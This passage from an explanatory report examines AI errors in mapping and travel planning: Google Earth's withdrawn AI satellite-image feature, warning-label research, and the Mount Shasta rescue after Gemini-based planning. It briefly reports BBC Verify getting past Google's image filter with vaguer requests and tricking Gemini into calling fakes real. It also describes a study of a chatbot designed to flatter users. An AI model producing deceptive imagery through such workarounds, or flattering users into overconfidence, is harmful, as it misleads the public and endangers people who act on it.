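Henk van Ess, a Dutch researcher who teaches people to verify online material, tried it that evening. He asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, an NPR report. Van Ess published his results, and 404 Media's *Google Earth’s New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images* brought them wider attention. The 404 Media reporter generated an image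 of a blast crater in Los Angeles, and NPR generated images of a fire at Iran's main oil terminal and a flood at the US Capitol. A researcher at the Federation of American Scientists generated an image with a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

Google at first defended the feature, saying that it blocked images on harmful topics and that every picture had an invisible watermark, SynthID, which Google's own tools could detect. Both safeguards sometimes failed. BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* reports that BBC Verify got past the block with slightly vaguer requests. According to the cartography blog The Map Room, BBC Verify also tricked Gemini into labelling some of the fakes as real.

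On 31 July Google announced it was "rolling back this feature" while it worked on "stronger guardrails". It said geospatial professionals had found good uses for the feature, but people were sharing screenshots that seemed to break its rules. A week later, Hong asked Google whether the feature would return and got no immediate answer (*Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, 2026).

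Van Ess asked for a nuclear plant in Iran and got one, so the model did what its user wanted, and none of these pictures was a hallucination. The problem was that Google had mixed generated views with recorded ones in the same product. Van Ess argues that the photographs in Google Earth are valuable because each has a date. If a building is missing from one picture and present in the next, it went up between the two dates. A generated picture has real coordinates and matches the light and angle of the photograph beneath it, but the scene did not exist on any date. According to van Ess, a fake of this kind still takes on the credibility of the map it was made from.

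Ed Parsons, who used to work at Google, went further and argued that if anything on the screen might be generated, people can't trust any of it. This is too strong for someone who opens Google Earth themselves, because generated images never appeared in the main view for other users. It is closer to the truth for someone who sees a screenshot on social media and can't tell where in the product it came from. Van Ess pointed out that an official can also now dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI, and that this only requires people to know the tool exists.

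People faked satellite images before this feature existed. Russia faked one after the downing of a Malaysian airliner in 2014, according to DW. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, a fake picture of a damaged American base in Bahrain circulated, and it seems to have been made from a Google Earth view with Google's AI. Real images later showed that the base had been hit, but in a different way. Forgers already needed only a screenshot and a second program, so the new feature saved them perhaps a few minutes per image. The feature matters mainly because it put the tool in front of people who would never have looked for one.

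Google Earth was already an imperfect record before July. Its pictures may be years old, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* mentions blurred prisons and military sites in France and Belgium. Viewers can see that a blur is covering something, but a well-made generated building hides the change.

### Why Google acted in a day and Apple took a month

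Apple took about a month from the BBC's first complaint to suspend its summaries, and Google took about a day. The difference had more to do with how easy each fault was to demonstrate than with the companies themselves. Anyone with a web browser could repeat van Ess's test in a minute, and several newsrooms did. Apple's errors were hard to reproduce because each summary depended on which alerts were waiting on a particular phone. The BBC could learn of a false headline only if a reader noticed it and sent a screenshot. Google also had less to lose by withdrawing its feature, since hardly anyone could have come to depend on it after one day.

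The two features also drew complaints from different groups. Apple heard from publishers whose names appeared on the false headlines. They had a direct interest in getting the errors fixed and could publicize them. Google heard from investigators, media-literacy experts and journalists, many of whom use Google Earth to check other people's claims.

Errors in navigation apps are more like Apple's than Google Earth's, but nobody as powerful as the BBC is there to complain. A restaurant's owner may never see a false description of it, and a customer who does probably won't report it. On this evidence, a navigation feature could make mistakes for a long time before its provider felt pressure to withdraw it.

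Both features were also fairly easy to withdraw because the older function was still there. Without the summaries, iPhones went back to displaying the publishers' alerts, and Google Earth still had its photographs. Google could withdraw Ask Maps just as easily, but on Android Auto it would have to bring back Google Assistant before withdrawing its replacement.

Apple switched off only one category of summary and later restored it with more warnings and, apparently, a better model. Google removed the entire feature and promised to improve its filters. Better filters would block more images of bomb craters, but they can't catch every harmful image, because some are harmful only in context. An image of an undamaged hospital, for example, is harmless unless the hospital has just been bombed.

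### Would a label have been enough?

A label could have solved part of Apple's problem. If the Mangione notification had been clearly labeled as written by Apple's software, readers would have known not to blame the BBC. But they would still have read the false claim that Mangione had shot himself, and they would have had to open the original alert to learn otherwise, which a summary is meant to make unnecessary.

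Google's generated images needed a label that stayed on copies, because the person who requested an image knew it was fake but people who saw it elsewhere might not. According to Google's documentation, the images carry both a visible and an invisible watermark, but Hong reports that they had only the invisible one. A forger can crop out a visible watermark, depending on where it is. An invisible one helps only people who suspect an image and check it, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks casual viewers will not check.

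Research on chatbots supports this doubt, although it is about text. In a user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people seldom looked at the sources of an AI answer. ChatGPT users looked most often, but they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Most participants were still satisfied with the answers. If people can discover an error only by opening the source link, and they are no more likely to open links under wrong answers, a 12% click rate leaves at least 88% of errors undiscovered.

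In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 52.2% said one reason they verify AI answers is to be accurate before passing information on. But respondents did not verify consistently, so many people could still share a fake satellite image without checking it.

### Experiments with warnings

Few experiments directly test whether a warning makes people check more. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and point out that a user may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Most studies measure only whether people end up relying on the answer. By that measure, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods reviewed.

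In one randomized trial in the review, medical students received diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with or without the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The notice made no detectable difference to how they used the advice. Another experiment, with 400 people, tested a permanent disclaimer on logic and estimation problems. Disclaimers reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

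That second result matters a lot for an app that is usually right. Suppose 5 of every 100 answers are wrong, and a warning makes users reject a fifth of all answers at random. On average, they would reject 1 wrong answer and 19 correct ones. After a few weeks, most people would sensibly start ignoring the warning.

More explicit warnings change what people think of a system more than what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect on their opinion of it. One that described the flattery and its effects lowered their rating of the chatbot's answers slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, but did little to reduce the chatbot's influence. Advice about a personal dilemma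 is harder to check than an address, so people might respond differently to a warning in a map.

Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that her team's continuing research on false AI advice has had similar results. Wrong advice made people more likely to say they would do something harmful, even when it came with a standard disclaimer.

A smaller study, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), showed 52 people short texts with disclaimers in various positions. The position made no significant difference to how much participants said the disclaimer influenced them. But participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as everyone else, so the question probably didn't measure what it was meant to.

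Specific warnings have shown more promising results. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. In another study, source links reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Apple's red warning is more specific than "can make mistakes" because it describes the actual fault, a change of meaning. But it appears when users choose their settings, perhaps months before they read a false headline.

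Google's set-up disclaimer for Gemini in navigation has the same timing problem. A more useful notice would appear next to the doubtful part of an answer. When Ask Maps placed Elliott Bay Books "one block east", for example, it could have marked the direction as unchecked and left the name and address unmarked. To do this, the app would have to track which words came from a place record or a calculation and which the model supplied itself.

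## The Mount Shasta rescue: what happens when people act on a wrong answer

Most of the generated errors described so far wasted people's time or money, but at the end of August 2026, three novice climbers were stranded overnight on Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in northern California, after planning their ascent with Google's Gemini. They had used Gemini as a general chatbot, in place of a guidebook or a call to the rangers, so this was not a fault in a navigation app. Nothing in the reports suggests that Google Maps or any other map misdirected them.

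### Thirty-six hours with food for eight

The men, from Roseville, California, camped by the springs on the Clear Creek route, at about 8,400 feet, on Saturday 29 August. FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* has the fullest timeline, based on a US Forest Service press release. The sheriff's account in FOX LA's *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (2026) matches it on the main times. The climbers' planned arrival time comes from TechRadar's *Google Gemini error leaves California climbers stranded*.

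| Time | Height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 3 a.m. | 8,400 ft | The climbers left camp with daypacks |
| 11 a.m. | | They had expected to be on the summit by now |
| Noon | | Recommended time for turning back |
| 1 p.m. | 11,000 ft | They discussed turning back, but went on |
| 3 p.m. | 12,800 ft | One group they met advised them to turn back, another to continue |
| 7 p.m. | 14,179 ft | They reached the summit |
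| 8 p.m. | | They phoned the authorities for directions |
| About midnight | 11,000 ft | They stopped for the night in Mud Creek Canyon |
| Monday, 9:30 a.m. | | Forest Service rangers reached them |
| 3 p.m. | 8,400 ft | They got back to camp |

They had packed food and water for an eight-hour climb but got back to camp 36 hours after leaving it. On the way down, the phone they were using for navigation died. One man, who had kept his headlamp in his pack to save the battery, fell and injured his knee at about 11,500 feet. A helicopter crew tried to lift the party out on Monday but gave up because of strong winds, so the men walked down with the rangers.

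The plan required the men to climb 5,779 feet in eight hours, or about 720 feet an hour. By 1 p.m. they had climbed 2,600 feet in ten hours, or 260 feet an hour. They should have reached the summit two hours earlier but were less than halfway up from camp. These heights and times must be approximate, because they imply that the party more than tripled its speed over the next two hours, but the men were clearly far behind schedule.

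### What Gemini said and what the climbers decided

Gemini's advice is known only from what the climbers said afterwards. The chatbot told them to pack much less food and water than they needed, according to the sheriff's statement in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) adds that Gemini recommended simple carbohydrates because fats "take too long to digest". Engadget's *PSA* also attributes the eight-hour estimate to Gemini, but the sheriff's statement refers only to the climbers' "planned 8 hour ascent".

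The news coverage doesn't include the conversation with Gemini or a reply from Google, which ABC News had asked for comment. Without the conversation, it isn't clear whether the climbers told Gemini that they were beginners, whether they asked about the ascent or the whole trip, or whether Gemini mentioned the noon rule. The climbers also used YouTube and a smartphone app to plan, so some of the plan may have come from those sources.

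The eight-hour estimate may well be realistic for fit climbers who know the mountain. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center advises climbers to start between 2 and 5 a.m. and turn around between noon and 1 p.m., which leaves 7 to 11 hours for the ascent.

The packing advice is harder to defend. If the supplies covered only the eight hours up, the men would have had nothing left for the descent even if everything had gone to plan. They probably couldn't refill their bottles either. A climbing ranger's July 2022 note in Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *Clear Creek* (2022) describes the route as hot, dry and dusty, with water only at the springs where these men camped. The advice about carbohydrates is common for hard exercise, but fat has more than twice the energy per gram, which would have been useful to the men when they ended up outside all night.

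Nick Meyers, the Forest Service's lead climbing ranger on the mountain, told Jefferson Public Radio that "it wasn't terrible information." He thought the men had poor mountain sense and made some bad decisions. The timeline supports his view. They went on at 1 p.m. and again at 3 p.m., although they weren't feeling great and one of the groups they met had told them to turn back. They also had no working backup when the phone died. According to TechRadar, the climbers admitted that they had "relied too much on AI" and not thought critically enough.

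Sheriff Jeremiah LaRue put more of the blame on the software, saying that AI tends to give people favourable information and make them seem "kind of invincible", according to Complex's *Three Novice Hikers Rescued From Mount Shasta After Trusting AI*. Meyers also thinks that AI could give inexperienced hikers too much confidence. The men may have attempted the climb because of an optimistic plan, but they then chose to continue. Complex notes that days after the rescue, Google announced a survival series in which teams use Gemini to navigate extreme environments.

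Climbers got into similar trouble on Mount Shasta before they had chatbots. In 2019, a man reached the summit by the Clear Creek route at 6 p.m. in a whiteout and got lost on the way down, according to a Mount Shasta Avalanche Center report. KOBI reported that in November 2020, three hikers running out of daylight "Googled a faster route down". One became separated from the others, and all three spent the night on the mountain. MyRCNS's *Three hikers rescued after cold night lost on Mount Shasta* (2020) adds that one of the three went to hospital as a precaution.

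### Hot springs in Tasmania and a canyon in Peru

In September 2025, tourists began asking the owner of the Weldborough Hotel, in a remote part of north-east Tasmania, how to get to the local hot springs. Unlike Mount Shasta, these springs do not exist. A blog post on the Tasmania Tours website had described "Weldborough Hot Springs" as a "tranquil haven" and a favourite among hikers. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) reports that the post was AI-generated.

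The hotel's owner, Kristy Probert, soon got about five calls a day, and at least two or three people turned up each day. A group of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to see the springs (Euronews, 2026). Probert offered free beer to anyone who found them. The local river is so cold that prospectors searching it for sapphires and tin wear wetsuits.

Scott Hennessey, who owns the tour company, said "our AI has messed up completely". He had outsourced the company's marketing to another firm and normally reviewed each post, but this one went up while he was abroad. The company has since deleted it.

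These tourists may never have used a chatbot. They read a recommendation in a real tour company's article, which also listed the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, so a warning not to trust chatbots would not have helped them. While the article was online, an assistant that searched the web could also have cited it as a source.

Searching for the springs on an ordinary map would have been a better check, because a place that exists only in a blog post isn't in the map's data unless somebody adds it. But a geocoder that falls back to a looser match could have returned the town of Weldborough, and a driver who didn't read the result carefully would have seen a normal route.

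In Peru, tour guide Miguel Angel Gongora Meza told the BBC, he met two tourists on their way to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which doesn't exist. They showed him a screenshot that was "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives", as ZME Science quotes him. The name combined two real places that had nothing to do with the description. A language model can easily produce such a name when it has no record to look up. The case could have ended worse, as the tourists had paid nearly $160 for a ride to a rural road, with no guide.

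Gongora Meza warned that people who follow such a plan can end up at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal, according to Futurism. The story relies on his account, and the reports don't firmly identify the program that produced the text.

### "Death by GPS"

People also followed conventional navigation devices into danger, often enough for the press to call it "death by GPS". *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of these incidents. Its examples include a tourist who drove a rental car across a beach into the Atlantic and a driver who set out for a nearby railway station in Belgium and ended up in Croatia.

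The researchers asked police departments and national transport agencies in the United States and Germany for data and found that nobody kept a database of such incidents. They turned instead to news stories, which public health researchers sometimes use to study rare events. They searched a news database for English-language stories from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and duplicates, they had 158 separate incidents.

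Two researchers trained in geography and computer science then classified each incident by seriousness, type, technological cause and other features. To check their consistency, both classified the same 40 articles. Their agreement on technological causes was 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Single-vehicle crashes were the most common incidents, followed by strandings. Missing information about roads, such as their surface or current condition, contributed to at least 38 incidents, more than 24% of the total. Incidents tended to be more serious when the device had distracted the driver. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* counts 52 deaths, and Literary Hub's *On Death by GPS and the Search for a Safer Navigation System* attributes more than half of the fatal incidents to wrong or missing data.

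Chatbots can have the same gap in their information. *Hikers Rescued After Using Google AI to Plan Disastrous Trip* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions a group who consulted ChatGPT before hiking near Vancouver in early May 2025. They walked into snow in sneakers and had to call a rescue team. The mountain was real, but the hikers, like many of the drivers in the 2017 study, didn't know the current conditions on their route.

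### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than one's own judgement or other evidence. It can lead people to follow an instruction they could see is wrong, as when a driver follows a device's directions onto a beach. It can also lead them to miss a problem because it isn't in the computer's output. For example, a climber may accept a packing list that looks complete without checking how much water they will need for the descent.

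The bias comes partly from experience. Drivers gradually stop checking a device that has been right hundreds of times, because checking seems like a waste of effort. Research cited by Lin and colleagues found that drivers who use GPS devices are less engaged with their surroundings. In a simulation, the devices also seemed to weaken people's memory of the environment and their sense of direction, which they would need in order to notice a mistake.

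A chatbot's answer gives its user less to check than a map, a guidebook or a ranger does. A topographic map of Mount Shasta shows the height to be gained and the canyon beside the route. A guidebook has an author and a date. A ranger can ask how fit the climbers are, or admit to not having been up the route recently. A chatbot's estimate of "eight hours" comes without such context, and a guess reads just like a well-supported figure. Links to sources would help, but people seldom open them.

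The climbers also found out about the problem much later than a driver usually would. A driver can often notice a wrong turn within minutes and turn round, but climbers don't really test a packing list until they are on the mountain, where they can still turn back but can't pack more water.

Putting a map next to the answer would not be enough by itself, because a map helps people notice an error only if they look at it. Many of the drivers in the 2017 study presumably had a map on the screen and could see the road as well.

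Automation bias also explains what the men packed for Mount Shasta better than it explains what happened later. By 1 p.m. the climb had shown that the eight-hour estimate was wrong, and the men knew they had a problem, because they discussed turning back. Their decision to go on looks more like reluctance to give up a summit after ten hours of effort, which also affects climbers who haven't consulted a chatbot.

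### How common is this?

Meyers told Jefferson Public Radio that 2026 was the first year he had seen visitor incidents involving AI. There had been three, and only this one required a rescue. In another, a visitor had printed an AI-generated map that Meyers called "terrible, like really bad". In the third, a woman was camping in a prohibited area because ChatGPT had told her she could.

For comparison, CBS News (2025) reported that the sheriff's office received six calls in a couple of weeks on the east side of the mountain in August 2025, so chatbots seem to contribute to only a few of the rescues there. But the count of three is a minimum, since rangers may not always learn how people planned their trip.

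If 24% of climbers used AI to plan and it had no effect on their safety, about 5 of every 20 rescued climbers would still have used it. To show that AI makes climbing more dangerous, researchers would have to find that rescued climbers use it more than similar climbers who get down safely.

The 24% is Futurism's figure for tourists in general, and other estimates differ widely. Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher quoted by Ralphs, puts the share at about 37%. Which?'s *AI can help plan a cheaper holiday* cites a travel association's figure of 8% for people in Britain. The surveys cover different people and probably different questions, and none gives a figure for climbers.

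Hardy also says research has found mistakes in 90% of AI-generated itineraries. That may be less serious than it sounds, because an itinerary contains many facts. If it has 20, and each has an independent 11% chance of being wrong, about 90% of itineraries will contain at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes will be details such as wrong opening times, and very few will be as serious as a canyon that doesn't exist.

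News reports are a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents happen. Lin and colleagues warned that their collection could overrepresent the kinds of incident that news organizations like to report. About a dozen outlets covered the Mount Shasta rescue, mostly from the same official statements. None would have covered an uneventful climb planned with Gemini, or a climber whom a chatbot persuaded to turn back at noon.

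Incident databases can add to the confusion. OECD's *Google Maps AI Error Endangers Hiker on Mount Fromme* (2023) describes a hiker in Canada who became stranded after following a trail that appeared on Google Maps but didn't exist. The entry, which has an AI-generated summary, treats this as an AI incident because Google uses AI in mapping. It gives no evidence that a model invented the trail, and an ordinary error in the map data seems more likely.

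### Advice from rescue services

The Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office advises climbers to call the local ranger station before a trip and "never rely solely on AI" for planning. It also tells them to turn around if they haven't reached the summit by noon. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center explains that an early turnaround leaves climbers time to get down before dark, and rescuers time to start in daylight if somebody gets hurt. The rule works whatever the source of a bad plan. If the three men from Roseville had followed it, they would have turned around below 11,000 feet, even if they believed everything Gemini told them.

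The Forest Service recommends carrying a paper map as a backup to electronic navigation, enough food and water for "a long day or two", warm clothing, a headlamp and an emergency bivy (a light shelter for an unplanned night out). Climbers can't count on a quick rescue. Wind stopped the helicopter in August and had also delayed the rescue of two climbers in March, after one slid about 700 feet, according to Sierra Daily News' *Mount Shasta Rescue Highlights Key Safety Tips for Climbers* (2026).

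The sheriff's office wants climbers to check often that they are on the right route and not to rely only on a phone or GPS device. A phone is still worth carrying. *MCSO Green Hornets Rescue Lost Hikers in Columbia River Gorge* (Multnomah County Sheriff's Office, 2025) describes two lost hikers in Oregon who texted a deputy their coordinates from a hiking app, which placed them near an overgrown trail in an area closed since a 2017 fire.

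For less dangerous trips, Hardy suggests asking hotel staff or hosts to look over an AI-generated itinerary. Anyone who phoned the Weldborough Hotel before setting out learned that there were no hot springs.
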